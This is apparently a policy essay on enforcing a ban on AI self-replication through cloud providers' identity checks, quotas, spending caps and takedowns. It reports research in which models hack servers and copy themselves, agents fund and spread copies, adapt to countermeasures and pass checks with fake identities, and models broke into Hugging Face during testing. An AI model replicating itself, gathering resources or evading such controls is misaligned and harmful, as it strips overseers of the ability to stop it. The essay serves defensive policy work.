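# Enforcing a ban on AI self-replication through cloud and compute providers instead of training rules

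## What a replication ban forbids and where a copied AI would run

An AI system replicates itself when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. Researchers worry most about autonomous replication, in which the system sets up the copy and keeps it running without human help. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that if the copies can make further copies, anyone who wants to stop them has to disable every one. Since 2024, scientists and campaigners have proposed replication bans, under which no AI system may copy itself, or be built to copy itself, without explicit human approval.

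One strategy for enforcing a replication ban relies on compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, from the largest clouds to small marketplaces for GPUs (the chips that do most AI work). It gives up on policing training because, to copy itself, an AI mostly needs the skills of a competent system administrator, and developers train those skills for ordinary commercial reasons. A copy has to run on some machine, and if that machine is rented, the company that owns it can ask who the customer is and can switch the machine off.

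### The wording of the bans

The best-known wording of a replication ban comes from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed the resulting statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The first of the five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that an AI must not "be able to copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and assistance. This red line covers both exact copies and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities".

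This bans a capability, so a system that could copy itself unaided crosses the line even if it never does so. The same statement's red line on power seeking bans an act instead, saying that no system should "take actions" to unduly increase its power. Read literally, the replication line has already been crossed, since researchers have had some freely downloadable models copy themselves in the laboratory.

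The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) organised it with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and more than 200 prominent people had signed it at launch. It urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The signed text does not mention replication, but the examples in the organisers' launch post include a prohibition on developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers add that they endorse no specific red line, so signing the Global Call does not amount to endorsing a replication ban. The example is again about capability, though it names the human acts (developing, deploying) that would break the rule.

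Other texts come closer to forbidding the act itself. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a line that AI systems must not cross. Governments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit recognised that severe risks could come from a system's "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight, including by replicating without approval, but they stopped short of a ban (passage reproduced on the project page *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*). "Propensity" is about as close as any of these texts comes to intention, and it refers to the system's tendency, not the developer's purpose.

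Small differences in wording can change what a ban forbids. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay by a researcher who writes as eggsyntax, gives a deliberately harmless example in which Alice tells her AI agent to make a copy of itself on a cloud service. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login to create a server, moves its files there and starts the copy. Alice has authorised this, so the Global Call's example would seem to allow it. The Beijing signatories asked for human approval *and assistance*, and it is unclear whether letting the agent use her login counts as assistance. A commenter on the launch post worried that a ban on self-replication could also cover harmless things like evolutionary algorithms, in which small programs copy themselves inside a larger one. Another replied that this is not the same as releasing a program that spreads through the internet. That seems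 right, but the rule then needs wording such as "on another machine". Even with that wording, it could cover an ordinary web service that starts extra copies of an AI model whenever demand rises. Presumably a standing permission would make this acceptable, but none of the proposals settles the point.

The Beijing statement and the Global Call do not give compute providers a role either. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers to have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. The Global Call's site describes a treaty, national regulators with licences and audits, and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also presents AI companies' safety policies as an example of red lines already taking effect. But Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped autonomous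 replication from the thresholds that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases.

In September 2026 the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. More than 27 heads of state and government signed it, according to AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society welcomed the call and asked governments first of all to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself. Their statement does not mention replication.

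### Two kinds of copy

An AI agent is a model set up to act on a computer as well as answer questions. Copying an agent means copying two parts. The first is the model's weights, which are a file of numbers. Anyone who has this file can run the model. The second part is far smaller and consists of instructions, notes, and a program that carries out the model's commands and sends back the results.

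A weight-carrying copy runs its own model from weights stored on hardware it can use. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied this kind in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They counted a replication as successful only if it left "a running, separated copy" that worked like the original and could keep running without it. That is why they chose mainly open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Customers can reach a closed model such as OpenAI's o1 only through an API, a connection for sending requests to the company's servers, so both the original and the copy stop working when the company shuts those servers down.

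An API-dependent copy has that weakness. It consists only of the small files and sends its requests to a model that a company hosts. The agents in eggsyntax's essay run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that became very popular in early 2026, and the files that distinguish one such agent from another come to about 50 kilobytes. Allowing a megabyte for history and to-do lists, eggsyntax compares this with roughly a terabyte for the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of a model with 500 billion parameters. Over a slow home connection, the megabyte would take about a second to upload and the terabyte nine days.

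API-dependent copies are much easier to make than weight-carrying ones, and eggsyntax expects to see them first. He likens them to computer viruses, which are costly and hard to eradicate but don't endanger civilisation. However, such an agent can change models. If one company refuses its requests, it can try another. If it switches to a good enough open-weight model, it becomes a weight-carrying copy and no longer needs any company to answer its requests.

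Air and colleagues tested a case that fits neither description well. Closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI cannot send out their own weights, so the researchers had them break into a server and install one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. This created an independent AI system that was not a copy of the one that installed it. The Beijing wording covers this only if the new system has "similar or greater abilities", and the Qwen model did worse on the researchers' task than the newest closed models that had installed it.

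### Training a model, running a model, renting a machine

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers a developer adjusts repeatedly while running vast amounts of data through the model. The largest models take thousands of linked GPUs weeks or months to train. Few customers can pay for that, and a provider could hardly overlook a customer training one.

Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. The weights have to fit in memory, and at the common two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 gigabytes. Air and colleagues ran a model of that size on a single data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes. A 500-billion-parameter model would need at least thirteen such GPUs, or fewer if engineers store the numbers less precisely. Pan and colleagues got successful replications from models as small as 14 billion parameters, which run on personal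 computers. An API-dependent copy can run on a cheap web server without a GPU, because the heavy computing happens at the model company.

Copying a model uses its existing weights, with no further training. So a rule that applies to training runs above a certain size, like the registration the Beijing signatories wanted, doesn't cover starting a finished model on a new machine.

A compute provider sells time on machines. A customer opens an account, adds a payment method, chooses a machine and within minutes can run almost any program on it, usually paying by the hour or second. The provider supplies the hardware, power and network connection. Its staff can see the account details, the bills, how heavily the machine is being used and how much data goes in and out, but they don't normally look at what the customer's programs are doing. A company that sells access to a model over an API sells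 the model's answers instead of machine time, and every request passes through the company's own systems. Some firms, such as Google, do both.

### The steps, and who could refuse

Researchers divide replication into different steps. Air and colleagues summarize RepliBench, a set of tests by Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, as having four parts: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights (copying them out of where they are held), deploying onto compute, and persisting. Pan and colleagues start later in the process, with a system that can already reach a target machine and must log in, transfer the files, and start the model and the agent program. None of these steps requires payment. For enforcement, it helps to divide the process by who could block each step.

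| Step | Who could refuse a weight-carrying copy | Who could refuse an API-dependent copy |
|---|---|---|
| Get weights or model access | The developer, if the weights are closed; in practice nobody, if they are open | The model company |
| Get money | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | The same firms, though free hosting lowers the sum |
| Get compute | A provider that rents out GPUs | Almost any web host |
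| Install | Nobody | Nobody |
| Persist | The compute provider, for as long as the rental lasts | The web host, and the model company at every request |

When a model's weights are public, little prevents an agent from completing the first step, obtaining a copy of them. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of copying them from its own machine, though nobody had instructed it to do so.

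An agent with no money of its own may still be able to pay for computing power. A user may have given it a card number or left a browser logged in to a payment service. eggsyntax lists other possible sources: gig work, prediction markets, new cryptocurrency tokens, donations and scams, though many such attempts fail. An agent that breaks into a machine, as in Air and colleagues' experiments, needs neither money nor a provider's consent.

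Persisting, unlike the rest, is never finished. A provider that let a copy in on Monday can still carry out a takedown on Thursday, which means finding the running copy and stopping it. The provider has to notice the copy first, and according to eggsyntax, an API-dependent copy looks like any other small web application that sends requests to a language model.

### Four places to run

How many of these refusals remain possible depends on where the copy runs. The strategy works best when the copy runs in a rented cloud account, because the provider has customer and payment records and can shut the copy down. The provider can also run an identity check to verify who the customer is, as banks do under "know your customer" (KYC) rules, and apply account controls such as quotas, spending caps and suspension. Alice's agent starts out in such an account, and Alice is answerable for it. If she stops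 overseeing it, it becomes an unattended AI workload, meaning an AI system on rented compute that no accountable person directs or checks.

An intruder can also use a stolen password or access key to start machines in the name of a customer who has already passed the identity check and has a working card. Checking identities at sign-up doesn't prevent this, but the provider can still shut the machines down, and the victim will eventually see the bill.

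A copy might never leave the company that made the model. Developers run their own large clusters, which already hold the weights and where AI agents may have legitimate access to many machines. If an outside company hosts the cluster, it sees one very large customer whose business is running AI. Whether anyone notices an extra copy depends on the developer's internal controls. AI Safety Connect and its partners want an independent authority to hold developers to safety requirements for internal use too, which would cover this case, unlike customer checks.

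A copied AI could also run on self-hosted compute, which is hardware that its owner runs, or that an intruder has taken over, with no compute provider in between. It includes gaming computers, university server rooms and company machines. If an intruder takes over a firm's web server, the server counts as self-hosted when the firm keeps it on its own premises and only the firm can switch it off, but the case is closer to a hijacked cloud account when the firm rents it from a provider that can switch it off. On self-hosted compute, an API-dependent copy still needs a model company to answer its requests, but a weight-carrying copy needs nothing from any company except electricity and perhaps an internet connection.

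How much of a replication ban anyone can enforce where copies run therefore depends heavily on coverage, the share of usable compute that sits with providers applying the controls. It also depends on whether those providers can tell an unapproved copy from the ordinary activity around it.

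## The argument for policing compute instead of training

Spelled out, the case for giving up on training and relying on compute providers has four steps:

1. Developers train the skills that replication takes for commercial reasons.
2. An inspector therefore can't recognise a forbidden training run by its content.
3. Every copy still has to run on some machine, and somebody has to pay for that machine or steal the use of it.
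4. So governments should enforce the ban where copies run.

The first three claims are mostly right, though each should be narrowed somewhat. The conclusion also requires that coverage be high and that providers remove copies faster than the copies multiply.

### What an inspector would see

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list what an AI agent would need to keep itself running without human support, including a digital wallet, a way to earn money online, access to cloud servers and a way to update its own code. They argue that all of this exists, so such agents would come from combining "already-deployed technologies". An agent could copy itself to a rented server using SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote machine, or by fetching its files from a code repository, and engineers do both every day.

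A developer who wants to sell a good coding agent will probably have it practise setting up a server, installing a program and checking that it works. In some exercises the program may well be a language model, since many customers want language models installed. An inspector who read the exercises would have no reason to object to any of them.

If a developer rewarded a model for each new machine on which it got itself running, anyone with access to the training exercises could see that it was being trained to replicate. So the claim holds for replication skills that are a by-product of other training, but not for those a developer trains on purpose. Such a developer could still escape notice by training an open-weight model a little further, which takes far less computing power than the runs inspectors are likely to watch.

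Regulators could also avoid the whole difficulty by ignoring the training and testing the finished model. The Beijing signatories' wording suits this approach because it bans a capability, and tests like RepliBench already exist. But customers pay for the same skills, so a regulator who acted on a positive result would have to keep good system-administration agents off the market, and probably more of them every year. A government could do that, but the argument for policing compute assumes that it won't. Its concession on training rules therefore has more to do with the useful products a ban would remove than with what inspectors can see.

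### Replication in developers' own frameworks

The largest AI companies have voluntary frameworks that set out which capabilities they test for and which safeguards a model must have before release. If these frameworks held back every model that could replicate itself, compute providers would have less to do. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies discussed here, now give replication less priority in their frameworks than they once did.

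OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates Tracked Categories from Research Categories. OpenAI tests models for tracked capabilities before release, and if a model reaches a high enough level, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing it. Research categories, which include "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation," are studied but have no release thresholds. Replication used to be part of the broader Model Autonomy category, which OpenAI split up in April 2025, keeping only self-improvement as a tracked category.

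OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says it left replication out because the threat models are "not yet sufficiently mature", and it may move replication back later. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thinks that defending only against moves one can lay out in detail is doomed, especially for replication.

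OpenAI's definition is narrower than the name suggests. The AI must survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, which OpenAI sets at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also do all this without using any capability from the tracked categories. An AI that broke into servers to copy itself would be using hacking skills, which OpenAI does track, so that route presumably falls under cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework therefore has its widest gap where an AI quietly rents servers without hacking, which is the kind of replication that compute providers are best placed to notice.

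OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, grades models by the risk that humans lose control of them. None of the grades mentions replication, but one example in the highest grade is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI describes these grades as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite is under way.

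As a commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post about the October 2024 revision, recalls it, Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that showed certain precursors of autonomous replication. The commenter complains that the revision reduced this trigger to a "checkpoint" without explaining why. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the same revision, adds that the old policy had aimed at containment, which includes stopping a model from sending out its own weights, while the new one covered only security.

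In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with what Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite, built around published safety goals and risk reports. The company's notes on its revisions from October 2024 to May 2026 describe changed thresholds for weapons and for AI research but don't mention replication, which fits Air and colleagues' account that replication no longer triggers stricter safeguards at Anthropic. The company is still concerned with related dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses misalignment in high-stakes settings at length and covers safeguards including the security of model weights and the monitoring of AI agents inside the company.

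These changes give the concession some practical support, because neither company still delays a model's release over its ability to replicate. But they are weak evidence that nobody could police replication at the developer, because both companies profit from selling the skills in question, and OpenAI's stated reason was that its threat models needed more work.

### Paying for a machine

A copy has to run on a machine, but how it gets that machine is less simple. Qu and colleagues' four levels of self-sustaining agent help explain this, because a provider has a different amount of power at each level.

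At Level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing power and the money, and can end everything by stopping the program or cancelling its passwords. A Level 2 agent holds its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs. In Qu and colleagues' notation, this means

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is expected revenue over some period and the costs are for running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Such an agent still depends on one host or one account, so a provider that closes the account stops it however much money it has.

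Level 3 agents set up new copies of themselves and pass on their keys, instructions and memory, so closing one account removes only one copy. Level 4 agents also change their own code and tactics when platforms act against them, so a detection method that works one month may fail the next.

Qu and colleagues accept that no fully independent agent of this kind existed when they wrote in April 2026, and that a large part of the difficulty was earning enough money to support itself. They cite a 2025 result from the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, in which the best agents succeeded 2.5% of the time. That figure is now badly out of date.

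An agent may not need to earn much to keep running, either. Qu and colleagues mention one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They also cite a claim by the Chinese company MiniMax that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. On those figures, the blogging agent could pay to run its own model around the clock and have about $32 a week left for everything else. That would leave little room for a drop in income, and it would be far too little to finance rapid copying.

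The machine could also be a gift, rather than paid for or stolen. Qu and colleagues expect some developers to release agents as open-ended experiments, and cite Spore.fun, a project that lets agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets reproduce and compete. An enthusiast could run copies at home for free, where no provider could shut them down.

### How fast takedowns have to be

According to Qu and colleagues, a family of Level 3 agents lasts if its spawn rate, the rate at which new working copies start up, exceeds its takedown rate. They give no values for these rates, and the numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

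Suppose a population of AI copies doubles every 5 days when nobody interferes. The 5-day figure is just a convenient one, though researchers have measured doubling times on small devices. Each copy then makes an average of 0.139 new copies a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 5), or one about every 7.2 days. The population doubles sooner than that because the new copies start copying too.

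If takedowns cut the average life of a copy to T days, the population grows at a daily rate of 0.139 − 1/T, so it shrinks when T is below 7.2 days. If a provider took two days on average to find and stop each copy, the population would halve about every two days. The population would keep growing if the provider noticed copies only when a monthly bill went unpaid.

All of this assumes that every copy is within some provider's reach. If 10% of new copies instead land outside coverage and survive there, while providers instantly remove the other 90%, each surviving copy produces 0.0139 surviving copies a day and the population doubles every 50 days. A single copy would then take about 1,000 days to become a million, compared with 100 days if nobody intervened. The delay is valuable, but the population still grows, and only wider coverage could slow it further because providers already act instantly.

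Copies outside coverage eventually disappear as machines break, owners reinstall their systems, or someone notices a computer working unusually hard. If these losses remove 1% of the copies each day, the doubling time rises from 50 days to about 180. If they remove 2% a day, the population halves about every 113 days and dies out. The population stays constant at a loss of 1.39% a day, which corresponds to an average life of 72 days outside coverage.

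The population dies out if a new copy lasts less than 7.2 days on average, counting all the places where it might land. A few long-lived copies outside coverage can therefore keep the average above 7.2 days even if many copies inside it are short-lived.

| New copies landing outside coverage | Doubling time with instant takedown inside and no losses outside | Population dies out if average life outside is below (instant takedown inside) | The same, if takedown inside takes one day |
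|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 days | 14 days | 13 days |
| 10% | 50 days | 72 days | 63 days |
| 1% | 500 days | about 720 days | about 620 days |

Reducing takedown time from a day to zero barely changes the result, while reducing the share outside coverage from 50% to 10% changes it a great deal. On these assumptions, a regulator with limited resources should bring more providers into the scheme before pressing existing ones to react within minutes.

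The model leaves out several factors, which would not all change its result in the same direction. Takedowns may depend on people, in which case a team that can close 100 copies a day can hold back a population of about 720, but a larger population will outgrow it. The share of copies landing outside coverage may also rise over time, because the survivors are the ones that found such places and may pass on what worked, as Level 4 agents would do deliberately.

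However, API-dependent copies may all rely on the same few model companies, and a company that recognised them could cut off many at once. Chance also matters while there are few copies. With background losses of 1% a day, the population grows on average, but there is still about a 72% chance that a single copy outside coverage and all its descendants will die out.

Qu and colleagues conclude that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". The example suggests that this claim is too strong for any particular family of copies, since good coverage and ordinary losses can together eliminate the family. The claim is still right in the sense that whoever launched the first copy can launch another.

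### Acting on training and acting on running models

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider a much bigger project, a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development. They distinguish between restricting training, post-training (further training of a finished model) and inference (running a model). They write that if dangerous systems already exist, governance "would need to focus on inference". A replication ban would start from a similar situation, since models that can copy themselves are already public.

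They also grade how ready the technology for each measure is. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, and "low" means no working prototype exists. The table sorts some of their measures by the activity each mainly affects.

| Measure | Acts on | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the computing power used for training | Training | High |
| Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Training | Medium |
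| Models that resist further training | Post-training | Low |
| Limits on releasing weights | Running and post-training by outsiders | High |
| Controls at the data centre, such as kill switches | Training and running | High |
| Software that monitors what code is running | Training and running | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Training and running | Low |
| Identity checks at cloud, financial and freelance-work companies | Running | Not graded |

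Several measures that matter for halting AI development do little against replication. Chips that can only run models are the clearest example, because a copy never needs to train anything. Of the measures that do affect running copies, only the blunt ones are ready. An operator can cut the power to a row of machines today, but software that can reliably identify what each machine is doing needs much more research.

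In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues include identity checks as a way to stop a rogue AI from spreading and gathering resources. They think an AI confined to data centres would be relatively straightforward to shut down. Finding out which hardware it is on could be "very difficult or effectively impossible", and they are unsure whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread across personal computers. The approaches they list for further research include turning off parts of the electricity grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse. If those are the alternatives, the case for keeping copies inside data centres from the start is strong.

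### Objections to leaving training alone

Nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them, and providers can't control copies on self-hosted compute. Barnett and colleagues note that authorities could keep dangerous models from spreading by preventing anyone from training them. A defender of provider controls can reply that training rules also come too late for models already in circulation, but those rules could still stop developers from training new dangerous models.

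A government could instead limit the release of the next model's weights. Such a rule applies to a public act by a known company, so no one has to infer intentions from a training run. It wouldn't prevent replication, which Pan and colleagues saw in models small enough to run on a personal computer. But it would affect how capable the copies on self-hosted compute are and how long they lag behind the best closed models, which is currently a matter of months. Provider controls therefore look much stronger alongside a release rule than alone.

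Another objection, that providers act only after a copy exists, is only partly right, because an identity check can refuse a copy a machine before it starts. For copies that do start, the growth model leaves out the harm they do before they are shut down. In the example, an average life of six days would make the population shrink, but copies would still have six days, on average, to steal or attack.

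Whether a takedown comes in time depends on what the copies can do. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that escape onto the internet, acquire resources and become extremely dangerous only after months or years of improving themselves. A takedown in the first week would be early for these agents, but it may be far too late for one that is already a first-rate hacker when it escapes.

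Oversight of developers may also catch dangers that don't involve rented machines. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, Clymer and colleagues recommended that developers have tools to detect AI agents misusing the company's own computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs, and security good enough to stop an AI from sending out its own weights. They also recommended that developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research.

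Constantin reports that OpenAI now samples every token (a small piece of text that a model produces) during training runs of its most capable models, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing bill. OpenAI was not using it on the model that broke out, because the company had underestimated what that model could do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds that the company contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) during research and closely monitors their behaviour when it deploys them internally.

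These safeguards monitor what a model does while it trains and limit what it can reach, so none of them depends on telling a forbidden training run from a permitted one. The concession about training is therefore much narrower than it sounds, because governments can give up on sorting training runs by their content and still supervise developers. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require both developers and the companies that host and run models to secure the systems they control. A government that relied on compute providers alone would miss a copy that never leaves its developer's own cluster.

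## Proposed identity checks and account controls

The most detailed plans for making compute providers enforce AI rules date from 2023 and 2024, when policy researchers were mainly worried about who might train the next very large model. The researchers borrowed the identity check from banking and applied it only to customers using more computing than all but a few companies would need. A copied AI needs far less, so under most of these plans providers would never check the account it runs in. The same controls could work against copies if providers applied them to much smaller customers, but the checks would then cost more and affect many more people.

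### The main designs

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make providers identify their largest AI customers. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate how many arithmetic operations each customer has used. Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold for the check at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the most advanced models, and cited an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million. Customers would trigger warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold and lose access at 100% if they had not passed the check.

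Providers would also report some customers to the government. These could include customers who are on a US sanctions or export-control list, whose money has no clear source, or who order much more computing than the leading models need. A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run the scheme and could order a provider to pause or end service.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim describe a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. They conclude that providers should make sure every customer is a legitimate legal entity. But their scheme mostly leaves out inference, which is the kind of computing a copy would do.

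*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for providers. As securers, they protect customers' models from theft. As record keepers, they record who rented which machines and for how long, which helps investigators after an incident. As verifiers, they confirm customers' identities and check roughly what kind of work the machines are doing. As enforcers, they limit or end service. One of the paper's examples of enforcement is disabling a "computer worm-like AI system".

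Their own feasibility ratings show a difficulty with that example. They rate closing an account as "highly feasible" because providers do it all the time. But they judge that a provider can't shut down a particular model everywhere it runs without looking at customers' code or data. So a provider can act at once if it knows which account holds a copy, but it can't search its machines for other copies without that access.

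These are now historical designs. Heim and colleagues used a US executive order of October 2023 as their case study, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Many later proposals keep the focus on large amounts of computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have providers log all use under verified identities, but would require them to refuse unverified customers only above a threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) deliberately leaves out hardware too small for a large training run, to spare people who pose little risk. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have providers report each customer's computing to the US government twice a year, calculated as

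operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

where utilisation is the share of the chips' capacity in use. Twice-yearly reports might reveal a Chinese company building up computing power through several providers. They would be of little use against copies that double every five days, as in the earlier example, because such a population could double 36 times between reports.

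Microsoft supported identity checks for AI customers in 2023. *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (The News International, 2026) reports that its president, Brad Smith, was due to renew the call for a US mandate on 8 December 2026. His proposal applies to customers who develop AI, so it may not cover someone who only runs a copy.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes controls based on the agent rather than the amount of computing, which suits a replication ban better. An AI agent that takes economically significant actions would need credentials from a registered legal entity with a human principal behind it. Businesses would have to check these credentials, and those that didn't might share liability for the harm. But copying an agent's files could also copy its credentials, so providers would have to detect when two agents presented the same ones.

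### From sign-up to closure

Heim and colleagues list the information that providers already collect when a customer signs up: names, email addresses, phone numbers, card details, the customer's apparent location and government-issued identity documents. They warn that customers can fake much of this. An identity check compares these details with a source the customer doesn't control, such as an official register.

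For companies, Egan and Heim want proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of the directors. They also want the beneficial owners, meaning the people who really control a company or hold at least a quarter of it. The provider would ask what the computing is for and, where relevant, who is subletting it. Subletting matters for replication because the owner of a machine may know only the reseller, not the person using it.

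The next check is the payment method. A bank card gives the provider indirect evidence of identity, because the bank has checked its customer, and it leaves a payment record that investigators can trace.

Cloud companies commonly set quotas that give new accounts few GPUs or none until the customer asks for more. If each copy of an AI uses one GPU, a quota of eight stops a ninth copy from starting in that account, regardless of what identity documents the customer provided. It won't stop a copy from opening another account, so quotas work best when each new account requires a new verified identity.

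A spending cap limits how long copies can run. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a cap of $500 a month pays for a little over ten days on one GPU. An agent with its owner's full login could raise a cap that the owner had set, but not one that only the provider can change. *The Law of Stop* (2026) makes the general point that a stop must rest on controls the agent can't alter, disable or get around.

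Egan and Heim would have providers watch accounts after sign-up for changes, such as a customer buying more computing than its stated project needs. A replication ban would also call for periodic re-verification, in which a real person confirms that they are still responsible for the account. That would catch copies whose owners have lost interest, which a check at sign-up can't do. But with monthly re-verification, a copy abandoned just after its owner confirmed would have a month to spread.

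Suspension stops the machines while the provider investigates, and closure ends the contract. Heim and colleagues also mention milder measures, including turning off one workload or reducing the available computing power, and they want customers to be able to appeal. The provider also has to verify who is asking for a shutdown, since an emailed request could come from an impostor. *The Law of Stop* recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

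Closing an account does not stop copies running at other companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer refused by one provider can spread its computing over several others or go to another country. Several designs therefore include warnings between providers. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Department of Commerce, Heim and Egan (2023) suggest using private set intersection for customers close to the computing threshold. This technique lets companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. For replication, sharing the identities behind accounts that providers had closed for running unapproved copies would be more useful. A mistaken entry could then shut an innocent customer out of the whole market, so the right to appeal would matter even more.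 Competition law may also restrict what rival companies can tell each other about their customers.

### A threshold far above one copy

The 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model, and Heim and Egan supported it as a starting point for identity checks. Heim and colleagues calculate that reaching this threshold takes about 60,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading GPU at the time, running for 90 days. A copy running on a single H100 would need about 14,800 years to reach it.

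A single account could run nearly 15,000 one-GPU copies for a year before crossing the threshold, and about 7,400 before reaching the 50% warning. Newer chips do more work per day, so it would take fewer copies to reach either limit, but still a very large number.

A US rule from November 2026 has a much lower limit, though for a different purpose. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that data centres abroad need a US licence if they supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 counts for roughly 15,800 points, so the limit equals about 760 of them, which is still far more than a copy needs.

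The table scales the estimate by Heim and colleagues down to lower thresholds. The 13-GPU copy corresponds to a model with 500 billion parameters.

| Threshold in operations | H100s needed to reach it | Rental bill at $2 per GPU-hour | Time for a one-GPU copy | Time for a 13-GPU copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 60,000 for 90 days | $259 million | 14,800 years | 1,140 years |
| 10^24 | 600 for 90 days | $2.6 million | 148 years | 11 years |
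| 10^22 | 6 for 90 days | $26,000 | 18 months | 6 weeks |
| 10^20 | 1 for about 5 days | $260 | 5 days | 10 hours |

In the earlier growth example, the population shrinks only if copies last less than 7.2 days on average. Of these thresholds, only 10^20 operations is low enough to trigger a check within that time on a copy running on one GPU. It is one-millionth of the threshold in the executive order, and anyone who rents a GPU for a week would cross it, including students and hobbyists.

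It is hard to say how many customers that means, because cloud companies don't routinely publish how many customers rent at each scale. Suppose ten customers cross 10^26. If each tenfold cut in the threshold multiplies the number of customers by ten, 10 million cross 10^20. If that takes a hundredfold cut, only 10,000 do. Both growth rates are guesses, and the true number could lie outside that range.

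Egan and Heim expect most customers to use very little computing and a few to use enormous amounts, with not many in between. If they are right, cutting the threshold a hundredfold would add few customers and catch hardly any copies, because the copies are among the small customers. A threshold low enough to reach them would also cover all the other small customers.

For a replication ban, it would be simpler to drop the threshold and check every new account that can rent a GPU. Egan and Heim suggest combining their scheme with an older US plan to identify cloud customers, so that everyone gets a light check and only the largest customers get a thorough one. The light check matters most for a replication ban. In 2024 the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* included a broad check like this, but only for foreign customers.

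### Which copies a check would stop

If every account needed a verified person or company behind it, an AI copy that signed up honestly in its own name would fail the check because it has no identity documents. It is unclear how often a copy could pass with a false identity. Researchers have tested AI agents on tasks of this kind, and Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that websites were already advertising convincing AI-generated pictures of fake identity documents.

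Even a fairly accurate check is weak if applicants can retry without penalty. If a check wrongly accepts 5% of false identities, an applicant who tries 20 times, with independent results, has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Shared warnings would help because companies could count a failed attempt elsewhere against an applicant.

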